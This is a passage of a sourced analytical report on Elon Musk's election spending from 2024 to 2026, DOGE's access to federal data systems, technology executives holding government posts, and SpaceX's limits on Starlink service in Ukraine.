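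Voters could not have known about all of Musk's spending before the election. He gave $20.5 million to RBG PAC, which ran advertisements likening Trump's position on abortion to that of the late Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The group started so late in the campaign that it didn't have to name its donor until December.

### 2025: a lost court race and an abandoned party

Musk next tried to influence the April 2025 election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. He and groups he funded spent more than $20 million supporting the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. America PAC paid voters $100 to sign a petition against "activist judges", and Musk handed out two $1 million checks at a rally in Green Bay. The state's attorney general sued, but the courts again declined to intervene. Musk argued that the state Supreme Court could redraw Wisconsin's congressional districts, and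 so decide control of the US House and perhaps the future of civilization. He also had a business interest, since Tesla had sued Wisconsin that January over a law that stops carmakers from running their own dealerships.

Schimel lost by 10 percentage points. The liberal candidate in a similar 2023 race won by 11 points when Musk was not involved, so Musk seems to have changed the margin very little. Turnout rose from about 1.8 million to 2.4 million, and Schimel received more votes than the winner had in 2023. Musk may have brought out many conservatives, but also about as many Democratic voters, because the Democrats campaigned against him by name.

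In May, Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) notes that he left himself room to resume if he saw a reason to. He then fell out with Trump over a tax and spending bill that he said would ruinously increase the national debt. On July 5 he announced a new party, the America Party, which would concentrate on two or three Senate seats and eight to ten House districts, enough to hold the deciding votes in a closely divided Congress.

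Musk did not carry out his plan for the America Party. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that he was backing away from it, partly to protect his relationship with Vice President JD Vance. Musk disputed the report. He had never entirely stopped supporting Republicans, and had given $15 million to three of their super PACs eight days before he announced his own party. *Inside Elon Musk's massive Texas rescue mission* (Isenstadt, 2026) reports that by December he and Trump had reconciled and he was donating to Republican causes again. Musk dropped the America Party by choice, because he either lost interest or decided that he had more to gain from the party in power.

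### 2026: the largest donor in American history

Musk had donated $445.6 million for the 2026 midterm elections by October 14, Mesa reports. America PAC received $216 million of this, mainly to get Republicans to vote. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, received $168 million, and its counterpart for the House received $30 million. No donor had ever given so much in one election cycle, and the next largest donors, Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, gave $150 million.

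Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quotes a later total of $486 million from Bloomberg, while Porter's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (2026) cites CNBC's count of $515 million. Both totals include about $41 million from the last stretch of the campaign, so they probably differ over earlier gifts, such as those to groups that don't report to the FEC. America PAC refunded $20 million to Musk after the election.

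More than $200 million went to Texas, where Musk lives and bases several of his companies. The Republican candidate for the Senate was the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, whose legal troubles and personal scandals had worried his party. The Senate Leadership Fund had warned donors in 2025 that nominating him could cost $150 million to $200 million. By late August 2026, Paxton was not advertising on television, though his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, was. Isenstadt says that Musk's political adviser, Chris Young, then called the fund's president and offered $5 million, and that within weeks this had grown into a very large joint operation.

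Musk gave a Senate Republican fund $75 million on September 9 and $83 million two weeks later, according to *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton* (Birenbaum and Serrano, 2026). Each time, the fund gave the same sum the next day to Texas PAC, a new group that began running advertisements for Paxton soon after the first transfer. The advertisements were on the air for about a month before the fund's filing showed who had paid for them. America PAC spent over $47 million more against Talarico, according to *Midterms* (Dina, 2026).

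Talarico won, as did Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, whose opponent Musk had also funded. Democrats won every statewide race in Texas, flipped nine Senate seats nationally and took both chambers of Congress, according to ABC News' *Musk regrets nearly $500 million midterm elections spending, says he’s not MAGA* (2026).

How badly Musk did depends on which candidates are counted. America PAC spent nearly $87 million on 44 federal races. Semblen's *Musk's Midterm Spending and Democratic Election Wins*, a digest of news coverage, cites a Reuters tally of the 37 House and seven Senate candidates he backed, of whom three had won, 39 had lost and two were in undecided races. Porter cites a BBC list of 106 candidates Musk backed, of whom only 44 lost. The BBC's longer list presumably includes more people in safe seats, who would have won anyway.

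### Musk's reasons

In 2024 Musk said he was defending free speech and preventing a future in which elections no longer mattered. He argued that Democrats were letting in immigrants, would make them citizens and would then win the swing states forever. He made much the same case four days before the 2026 election, according to *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses* (Commander, 2026). He wrote that if Democrats won the presidency and Congress in 2028, they would legalize everyone living in the country illegally, make Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia states, and enlarge the Supreme Court, turning America into a one-party state. To prevent this, he wanted at least 51 Republican senators in 2029, and he called every other reason for voting Republican "irrelevant" by comparison.

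This explains the focus on Texas fairly well, because a senator elected in 2026 will still be in office in 2029. The prediction itself is much less convincing, because it assumes that Democrats would be united and ruthless enough to do all this and that the new citizens would reliably vote for them. Immigrants also normally need about five years of permanent residence to become citizens, so legalization could not quickly produce a new majority.

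Musk's politics have cost his business a good deal, and he continued long after the damage was obvious, which suggests conviction. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues at Yale compared Tesla's sales in more and less Democratic counties. They estimated that Tesla would have sold at least a million more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 if Musk had stayed out of partisan politics.

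He also had much to gain from Republican government. *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand* (Barrow, 2026) describes technology leaders aligning themselves with Trump while they sought contracts and favorable policies on taxes and AI. Tesla's and SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 4% the day after the midterms while the wider market rose, so investors apparently thought the result was bad for Musk's companies. Talarico accused Musk of trying to buy a senator and a state park but, as Mesa notes, offered no evidence of a deal over the land. Hinojosa sued for more than 1,000 pages of messages between the sitting governor's office and Musk. A judge ruled for her in October, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

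Musk's tone softened soon after the defeat. Before the election, he had written that the fate of Texas and America was at stake. Two weeks after it, he told a New York Times conference that he was "not MAGA", that he had wanted checks and balances rather than a supermajority for either party, and that Texas would be fine under Hinojosa, whom he called quite moderate. Democrats were about to take over Congress and had promised to investigate technology companies' dealings with the Trump administration. Wanting to get on with the winners would explain the change, although his remark about checks and balances fits what he had written before the vote. He seems to have believed in the cause, and to have stopped talking about it when that suited his business interests.

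### Endorsements abroad

On December 20, 2024, two months before Germany's federal election, Musk wrote on X that only the AfD, a far-right party, could save the country. He repeated the endorsement in an article for a German newspaper, whose opinion editor resigned over it. On January 9 he held a long live conversation on X with the party's leader, Alice Weidel. Later that month he spoke by video at an AfD rally and said that Germans focused too much on past guilt.

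The AfD won 20.8% of the vote in February, twice its 2021 share and its best federal result until then. But it was already polling at about 19% when Musk endorsed it, and the small rise after that may have had other causes. On the evening of Musk's first post, a man from Saudi Arabia drove a car into a Christmas market in Magdeburg, and in January an Afghan asylum seeker stabbed a small child to death in Aschaffenburg. Both attacks put immigration, the AfD's main issue, at the center of the campaign.

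The AfD looked far stronger on X than it was. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) collected more than fifty polls that users had run on X since November 2024. On average, the AfD got 44% in these polls and the Christian Democrats 12%, but the Christian Democrats led by about eight points in conventional polls. Anyone on X can vote in such polls, so they measure which party's supporters were most active there. They don't show whether Musk attracted those supporters or changed anyone's vote. They may have helped to mislead him if he judged German opinion by what he saw on X.

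In Britain, Musk promoted Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK, and there was talk of a very large donation. In January 2025 he abruptly said that Farage should be replaced, after Farage declined to support the jailed far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Cameron observes that Musk's promotion of Reform appeared to coincide with its rise. But Musk is unlikely to have caused that rise, because the party made its record gains in local elections that May, four months after he called for Farage's replacement. Musk now backs Restore Britain, a smaller party that split from Reform.

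Musk probably had more effect on what British politicians talked about. In the first days of 2025 he posted relentlessly about a years-old scandal in which gangs had sexually abused girls in English towns, and accused Prime Minister Keir Starmer of complicity. The government, which had resisted a national inquiry, ordered a quick review in January and agreed to an inquiry in June, when the review recommended one. Opposition politicians and victims had also been demanding an inquiry, but Musk made the subject much harder to ignore.

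In 2024 Musk publicly defied orders in Brazil to block certain accounts, and the country's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide for about forty days until the company paid its fines and complied. Musk has since shown support for the movement of former president Jair Bolsonaro, whose son Flávio lost the October 2026 election to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. David Nemer of the University of Virginia told Cameron that American pressure on behalf of the platforms had strengthened Lula's government by making platform regulation a question of national sovereignty.

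On October 13, 2026, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot accused Musk of orchestrating online harassment campaigns against European leaders and warned of foreign interference in France's presidential election in April and May 2027. Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026) reports that Musk had recently told his 241.5 million followers that immigration was a gradual invasion and its supporters were traitors to their countries. The post is documented and, though inflammatory, is ordinary political speech, but the claim that Musk organizes harassment is so far only Barrot's allegation.

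### What the money changed

Neither Musk's losses in 2026 nor Trump's victory in 2024 proves whether Musk's money had an effect. Suppose a donor supports ten candidates who would each have lost by six points, and the money gains each of them two points. All ten still lose. Another donor who gives to ten candidates certain to win would have a perfect record whether or not the money helped. Musk entered the Texas race because private polls suggested that Paxton's chances were sinking, so a poor result was likely from the start.

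National opinion also affects election results. In 2026 Trump was unpopular, prices were high and the country was in an unpopular war with Iran. Republicans lost seats in many states where Musk spent little. In 2024 national opinion had shifted toward Trump. His margin improved by about six points nationally compared with 2020, but only by about three and a half points on average in the seven swing states where America PAC concentrated its work. Democrats concentrated their efforts in the same states, so the smaller improvement there doesn't show that the canvassing backfired.

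The effect of Musk's donations on the Texas election is hard to measure because there is no comparable election without them, and they also affected races he didn't choose. Isenstadt reports that his money for Paxton let Republicans spend more in Kansas and South Carolina, where they still lost. In response to Musk's spending, Talarico presented himself as David against Goliath and raised $64 million in the third quarter, compared with Paxton's $18 million. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, spent $16.5 million supporting Talarico. Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much for so little, but added that the result might have been much worse without it.

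Researchers have found better comparisons in other elections. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, the economist Steven Levitt (1994) studied House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, which largely controls for differences in their appeal. An extra $100,000 of spending, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared neighboring counties that received different numbers of presidential advertisements because they belonged to different television markets. A one-standard-deviation increase in a candidate's advertising advantage improved the candidate's margin by about half a percentage point. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and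 Christopher Warshaw (2022), used similar comparisons and found much larger effects in races for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates.

Personal contact seems to change even fewer minds. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, most of which tested canvassing, phone calls or mail. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on which candidate people chose. Such experiments could easily miss an effect as small as the half point from television, so the findings are compatible.

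Canvassing can still bring out people who already agree. Donald Green, Mary McGrath and Peter Aronow found in *Field Experiments and the Study of Voter Turnout* (2013) that a conversation at the door raised turnout by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Trump won Pennsylvania, the most important swing state, by about 120,000 votes. To produce that many extra votes at this rate, canvassers would have had to talk to 4.8 million Trump supporters (120,000 ÷ 0.025) in a state where about seven million people voted. America PAC's canvassing therefore almost certainly did not decide the result there by itself.

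Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler (2018) found evidence of larger effects in *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*. They compared people who saw the same television advertisements in 2012 but lived on different sides of a state border, with heavy ground campaigning on only one side. They estimated that the presidential campaigns raised turnout in the most heavily targeted states by seven or eight percentage points. Both parties contributed to that increase over many months, and many of the added votes would have canceled each other out.

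Musk's spending may thus have moved some races by a point or so, which would matter in a close election. It was least likely to matter in Texas, where voters saw more than $500 million worth of advertising and would have learned little from each additional commercial. Donors have a better chance of swaying smaller contests, including primaries, but their candidates can still lose. In January 2026, Musk gave $10 million to a group supporting Nate Morris for the Senate in Kentucky, but Republicans nominated Andy Barr.

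Donors can also gain influence over the winner, whether or not they changed the result. Trump had good reason to be grateful to Musk in November 2024, and soon gave him a leading role in cutting the federal government.

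## Musk and other technology executives in government posts

Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Only Congress can create a real department, so Trump renamed an existing White House technology unit the US DOGE Service and set up a temporary organization inside it that would expire on July 4, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), tasked DOGE with modernizing federal technology and software. Each agency head had to form a DOGE team of at least four people and give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

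The order did not give DOGE the power to fire anyone or cancel a contract. Further orders in February gave the agency teams a role in cutting staff, regulations, contracts and grants, but agency heads still had to sign the decisions. DOGE's influence therefore depended on access to the systems and on the belief that the president supported Musk.

### An adviser without formal authority

Musk became a special government employee, a category meant for outside experts who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. He could keep running his companies, and his financial disclosure stayed confidential.

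When states sued over Musk's role in DOGE, Joshua Fisher, a White House administrator, told the court under oath that Musk was a senior adviser to the president, did not work for DOGE and could not make government decisions himself (*Declaration of Joshua Fisher*, 2025). Two days later, Trump told an audience in Miami that he had put Musk "in charge" of DOGE (Fortune, 2025). Musk said "we" when describing what DOGE had done (Fowler, 2025).

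The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm officials who hold major authority. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland found that Musk, whom the Senate had not confirmed, had probably exercised such authority unlawfully in shutting down the US Agency for International Development. An appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later, reasoning that Musk could have had great influence as an adviser without holding an office.

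### Payment, personnel and data systems

DOGE staff went early to the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes most federal payments. David Lebryk, the senior career official there, left at the end of January 2025 after a dispute over their access. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later found that the Treasury's DOGE team had broad access to three payment systems between January 20 and April 11. The bureau had not fully set up the controls needed for such users, and one team member did not properly secure sensitive information.

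The Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, and the Department of Education also opened their systems to DOGE. Professional organizations and individuals sued both agencies and the Treasury under privacy law and won an injunction, but an appeals court suspended and then vacated it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Early Block on DOGE Access to Data Vacated by Appeals Court*.

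The public does not know how much DOGE staff could see in agency systems. For GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published that September, auditors asked six more agencies about their teams' access. Four reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems but did not give enough information to establish how much access each person had. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer the question about systems. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

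GAO examined the period from April 16 to July 25, 2025, at the National Labor Relations Board and found no evidence that DOGE staff entered any of the personnel systems they had asked to use there. However, a whistleblower at the board had alleged that DOGE staff removed data in early March, before that period. The board denied that any breach had occurred.

### How DOGE got into Social Security

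The Social Security Administration holds earnings, bank and often medical records on nearly every American. Much of what is known about DOGE's arrival there comes from sworn statements by Tiffany Flick, the acting commissioner's chief of staff, who opposed giving DOGE access to the records. Judge Ellen Lipton Hollander recounts Flick's statements in her *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

On January 30, 2025, Leland Dudek, an adviser in the agency's anti-fraud office, told Flick that two DOGE associates would be joining. One of them, Michael Russo, became chief information officer on February 3 and asked to bring in Akash Bobba, a software engineer already working for DOGE at several agencies. Problems with Bobba's background check delayed him for several days. On February 10, Steve Davis, a DOGE manager and longtime lieutenant of Musk's, joined Russo in demanding that Bobba get access that day.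 The agency swore Bobba in by telephone at about 9 p.m.

Flick offered him an anonymized, read-only copy of the master file of Social Security numbers, in an isolated system. The agency normally gave fraud auditors this kind of access, and showed them identifiable records only for cases that looked suspicious. The copy was made in a hurry and had errors, but Russo did not wait for a corrected one. He obtained an opinion from the government's chief information officer that he could give Bobba all the agency's data, and demanded "everything, including source code".

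Michelle King, the acting commissioner, asked why Bobba needed so much and got no answer. On February 16 the White House emailed her that Trump had made Dudek acting commissioner, although Flick understood that Dudek was on administrative leave at the time. King left after more than 30 years at the agency, and Flick retired. Dudek then gave the DOGE team the access it wanted. People familiar with the matter also attributed King's departure to her refusal to grant that access, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. The White House responded by praising its nominee for permanent commissioner.

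Anthropic's argument that a power grab needs "many hands" depends on refusals having a cumulative effect. The refusals by King and Flick delayed DOGE by about a week, because the president could replace King and DOGE needed just one willing employee. Officials could perhaps have held out longer if the request had been more plainly wrong. But an elected president wanted his appointees to look for fraud, and Dudek had reason to think he was obeying a lawful instruction.

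Two unions and an association of retirees sued on February 21. On March 20, Hollander issued a temporary order that barred the DOGE team from personally identifiable records and told it to delete those it had. Team members could still use anonymized data, and could see particular records if they explained in writing why they needed them. Hollander kept the restrictions in place with a preliminary injunction on April 17. By then the team had eleven members, and Flick estimated that only 30 to 40 of the agency's roughly 57,000 employees had equally broad access.

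On June 6 the Supreme Court suspended the injunction over three dissents. In April 2026 the full appeals court vacated it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026), the majority likened unauthorized access to going through someone's wallet and found this harm sufficient for the plaintiffs to sue. But it found that the harm was not the "irreparable" kind a preliminary injunction requires, because a court could still award damages or order a remedy later.

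By then the government had admitted that some of what it had told Hollander was wrong. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, sent the appeals court the government's corrections from January of that year. A DOGE team member had searched identifiable records on March 24, four days after Hollander's order. Earlier that month, team members had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved, and the agency could not determine what they had put there. One member had copied Davis on an email with an encrypted file that the agency believes held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people.

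The most political disclosure was that an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states had asked two team members to analyze voter rolls, and one of them had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with the group. The agency had seen no evidence that anyone gave the group Social Security data, but it referred the matter to the office that enforces the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity. The corrections do not connect Musk to the agreement.

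Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Hollander ordered the government to hand over evidence, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. The Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) argued that the dispute was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. Hollander's *Order* (2026) rejected the motion in June, and the case continues.

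DOGE found little of the fraud it was looking for. Musk had said that a search of the Social Security database showed 20 million dead people marked as alive. The agency's inspector general had described much the same problem in 2023. Records for 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier contained no date of death, but only about 44,000 of them were receiving payments, and some of those were presumably still living. Dudek gave 15 hours of interviews for Hager's *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (2025), in which he described the DOGE team as "a bunch of people who didn't know what they were doing". Several team members still took permanent jobs at the agency, including its top technology posts.

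### What DOGE saved

During the 2024 campaign, Musk suggested that he could cut at least $2 trillion from the federal budget, and he later spoke of $1 trillion. DOGE eventually claimed $215 billion in savings on its website. In *DOGE Got Audited, and the Receipts Were a Mess*, Burgat (2026) writes that about $110 billion of the claimed total was for canceled contracts, grants and leases, which DOGE itemized on a page called the Wall of Receipts. The rest was for staff cuts, changes to regulations and lower interest payments.

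GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) examined the itemized savings that DOGE claimed. DOGE had not followed its own stated method for most of the contract savings, and had published too little for anyone to verify how it calculated 96% of the grant savings. Of the 264 leases listed, 108 were already being terminated before DOGE existed. DOGE also claimed $1.7 billion in savings from an IT contract for military hospitals and clinics that the Defense Department never canceled or reduced. GAO's auditors found potential savings in some contracts but did not calculate their own total, and DOGE did not respond to their questions.

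In August 2025, Politico examined $32.7 billion in contract savings claimed by DOGE and found that about $1.4 billion was real. Much of the gap arose because DOGE counted contracts' ceilings, the most an agency could spend under them. For example, if a contract allows an agency to buy up to $100 million of services, and the agency has spent $20 million and plans to spend $10 million more, canceling it saves $10 million. Counting the unused ceiling puts the savings at $80 million.

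Total federal spending rose by about 4% in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly because of benefits and interest payments, which DOGE had little power to cut. DOGE changed the government's workforce more than its budget. According to the government's personnel director, about 317,000 federal employees left during 2025 and 68,000 joined. However, the administration wanted a smaller workforce and would have cut jobs without Musk.

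### Musk's companies and the agencies that regulate them

A federal criminal law bars officials, including special government employees, from taking part in particular matters that affect their own finances. The Washington Post found that Musk's companies had received at least $38 billion in government contracts, loans, subsidies and tax credits over the years, and many agencies regulated them. The White House said that Musk would excuse himself if a conflict arose, which left him to decide when one had arisen. Musk told critics that people would notice any self-dealing because DOGE worked so openly.

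On the day Trump took office, Musk and his companies faced 65 actual or potential actions by 11 agencies, according to Democratic staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In April 2025, the staff estimated that 40 of these exposed him and the companies to $2.37 billion in liability. This is a partisan estimate of the liability he stood to avoid, and the staff did not show that he had any case dropped.

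Several government actions that appeared to benefit Musk's companies have other possible explanations. DOGE staff entered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in February 2025 and Musk posted "CFPB RIP", ten days after X had announced a payments service that the bureau might have supervised. But Republicans had wanted to abolish the bureau for more than a decade. The Food and Drug Administration dismissed about 20 people in an office that was reviewing Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, but this was part of a mass dismissal of recent hires across the government, and the agency soon asked some of them back. Suspicion about a State Department plan to buy $400 million of armored Teslas was mostly mistaken, because the plan dated from the Biden administration. The department put it on hold.

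Musk clearly had a conflict of interest, because he was advising on cuts to agencies that were investigating, regulating or paying his companies. No one has proven that he used his position to benefit them. Proof would require records of what he asked for, and DOGE withheld most of its records from outsiders.

### The break with Trump

Cabinet secretaries were the first to limit Musk's power. After several of them clashed with him over dismissals, Trump told them in March 2025 that they were in charge of their own staff. In April, Tesla reported that its quarterly profit had fallen 71%, and Musk told investors he would spend much less time on DOGE. He left at the end of May, as he reached the 130-day limit on his appointment.

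Within days, Musk called Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination". Trump had just withdrawn the nomination of Musk's ally Jared Isaacman to run NASA, and the bill ended tax credits for buyers of electric cars, so Musk had personal and commercial grievances as well as his stated worry about the national debt. On June 5 he wrote that Trump would have lost the election without him. Trump replied that the easiest way to save billions was to terminate Musk's government subsidies and contracts.

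Musk then announced that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Without it, NASA would have depended on Russia to get its crews there. A few hours later, a little-known X user advised him and Trump to cool off, and Musk replied that SpaceX would not decommission Dragon. Tesla's shares fell 14% that day, reducing its market value by about $150 billion. The following week, Musk said that some of his posts about Trump had gone too far.

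Trump did not carry out his threat either. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to the Defense Department and NASA to cancel. Later that month Trump wrote that he wanted Musk's companies to thrive. The two men shook hands at a memorial service in September, and Trump nominated Isaacman again in November.

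Musk had very little leverage over policy. Trump signed the bill on July 4 without the tax credits, despite Musk's enormous donations in 2024 and his audience on X. Musk had much more leverage as a supplier, but it mainly protected SpaceX's contracts, because the government could not quickly replace the company's rockets and spacecraft. If he had used it to pressure the government, SpaceX would have lost its largest customers' trust. After June 5, officials at NASA and the Pentagon reportedly urged rival companies to speed up their own rockets and spacecraft. The head of an AI company that the government depended on would be in a similar position, with more leverage the longer a replacement would take.

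DOGE did not last long without Musk. The government's personnel director said in November 2025 that it no longer existed as a central body. Williams (2026), in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*, also dates its real end to late 2025. Mion (2026), in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*, reports that it formally ended on July 4, 2026, far short of its goals. Only the temporary organization expired, and GAO points out that the wider DOGE Service and the agency teams could continue. Musk said in December 2025 that DOGE had been "somewhat successful" and that he would not do it again.

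### David Sacks and AI policy

Trump made David Sacks, a venture capitalist and friend of Musk's, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had more lasting influence on AI policy than Musk did. He helped write the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, argued for selling more American AI chips abroad, and promoted the December 2025 order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

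Sacks was also a special government employee and stayed at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Conflict-of-interest law lets the government grant a waiver when an official's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. Sacks received one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that summer. He and his firm had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency-related holdings, and White House lawyers judged that the remaining holdings were a small part of his wealth.

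The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, directly or through funds, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger", and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. That count probably overstates the conflict, since almost any software company had ties to AI by 2025. But the waivers did not include the value of the investments he kept, so outsiders could not check the lawyers' judgment.

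Democratic senators also asked whether Sacks had exceeded his 130-day limit. He gave up the post in March 2026 but remained co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to the council that month.

### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI and an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, was to advise the Army on adopting new technology. They skipped the usual basic training and were to serve about 120 hours a year, partly from home.

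The four could keep their jobs and shares. The conflict-of-interest law applies to reserve officers on duty, and the Army said that they would not work on anything involving their employers. That restriction is difficult to maintain when the employers sell what the Army wants to adopt. Three days after the ceremony, the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and in August the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion. Deals of this size take months to negotiate, so they almost certainly did not result from the commissions. A better reason for concern is that the four could influence what the Army thinks it needs, long before anyone writes a contract.

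### The case for such appointments

Governments need people who understand AI and software but seldom pay enough to hire them. Part-time appointments give governments access to their skills, but these appointees may not understand the work of the agency they join. At Social Security, according to Hager, the DOGE team neglected badly needed technical upgrades while it searched for fraud that it did not know how to find.

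Supporters also argue that executives who serve a president are more accountable than those who lobby from outside. Trump announced before voters elected him in 2024 that Musk would lead an effort to cut spending, and he could dismiss Musk at any time. In this view King, an unelected official, was obstructing the president's program. The argument is serious and explains why DOGE was not a power grab, but it holds only if voters, Congress and the courts can find out who decided what. The White House told a court that Musk had no authority while Trump told the public that Musk was in charge, and DOGE ignored Congress's auditors.

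The remaining objection is that executives keep their business interests, and a well-tried remedy is for them to resign from their companies. William Knudsen resigned as president of General Motors in 1940 to organize American arms production, and the Army made him a lieutenant general in 1942. Isaacman agreed to resign as chief executive of his payments company before the Senate confirmed him as head of NASA in December 2025. Musk, Sacks and the four lieutenant colonels did not have to choose between their company positions and government service.

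## Suppliers that limited military use of their technology

Musk dropped his threat to retire SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft within hours of making it, but in two other disputes a technology company did withhold something a military wanted. In 2022 SpaceX limited where Ukrainian forces could use Starlink, its satellite internet service, and in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI models for two purposes.

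### How Ukraine came to depend on Starlink

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, Russian hackers disabled a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Musk for Starlink, and Musk switched it on within hours. SpaceX, Western governments and private donors later supplied tens of thousands of terminals, the small dishes that connect users to the satellites. Soldiers used them to send drone video to artillery crews and to communicate where Russia had destroyed or jammed other networks. Ukraine also put them on sea drones, where they help operators steer and identify targets, as an analyst at RUSI, a British defense think tank, explains in *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025).

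Starlink divides the ground into hexagonal cells, each roughly 15 miles across. Every terminal reports its position, and SpaceX's software allows or blocks its connection depending on the cell it is in. The company can therefore turn off service remotely across an area, and it can also block individual terminals. It kept service off in most Russian-held territory so that Russian troops could not use it. SpaceX had to update the boundary whenever the front line moved, and Ukrainian troops who advanced faster than the updates lost their connection.

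### The refused request near Crimea

In September 2022, Ukraine sent sea drones full of explosives toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. The drones lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometers of Crimea.

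Musk replied that there had been no coverage there to turn off. He said Ukraine had made an emergency request to extend service to Sevastopol, and that he refused because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson then corrected his claim that Musk had made the decision on the night of the attack. Musk had told him that the policy was already in place, that the Ukrainians had not known about it, and that he had only reaffirmed it that night. The Washington Post corrected its extract from the book.

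The corrected version relies largely on Musk's own statements, though it is consistent with the American sanctions on Crimea. Musk later said the sanctions barred SpaceX from providing service there without government approval. He also said he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to turn on service there.

Musk feared that an attack on the fleet would lead to nuclear war. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones anyway on October 29, and Russia responded by suspending a grain export deal for a few days. Musk's fear was not absurd, since Biden was also warning of nuclear war that month. But the Ukrainian government, which was better placed to judge and had far more to lose, had decided to take the risk.

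### The reported shutdown near Kherson

A more serious incident occurred the same month, Reuters reported in July 2025. As Ukraine was retaking territory in the south, Musk allegedly told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson. Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025), which carries the Reuters story, attributes this to three people familiar with the command. Employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine.

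The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* recounts that Ukrainian troops were then trying to encircle Russian forces near the town of Beryslav. The Starlink shutdown blinded their drones and left units without communications, and the encirclement failed. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could offer little explanation, according to The Asian Age (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* reports that Musk's motive was again fear of nuclear escalation. Ukraine recaptured the area in November.

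SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*, a Particle.news digest. The outages are well established, because the Financial Times described them in October 2022. But troops who advanced into cells that SpaceX had never activated would also have lost their connection, so outages alone do not prove that anyone ordered a shutdown. The evidence for an order comes from three anonymous people, and no published document confirms it.

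By the corrected account, Musk declined to extend service near Crimea. If Reuters' sources are right, he went further near Kherson by ordering employees to cut off service that soldiers were relying on in battle, and they complied.

### What later agreements changed

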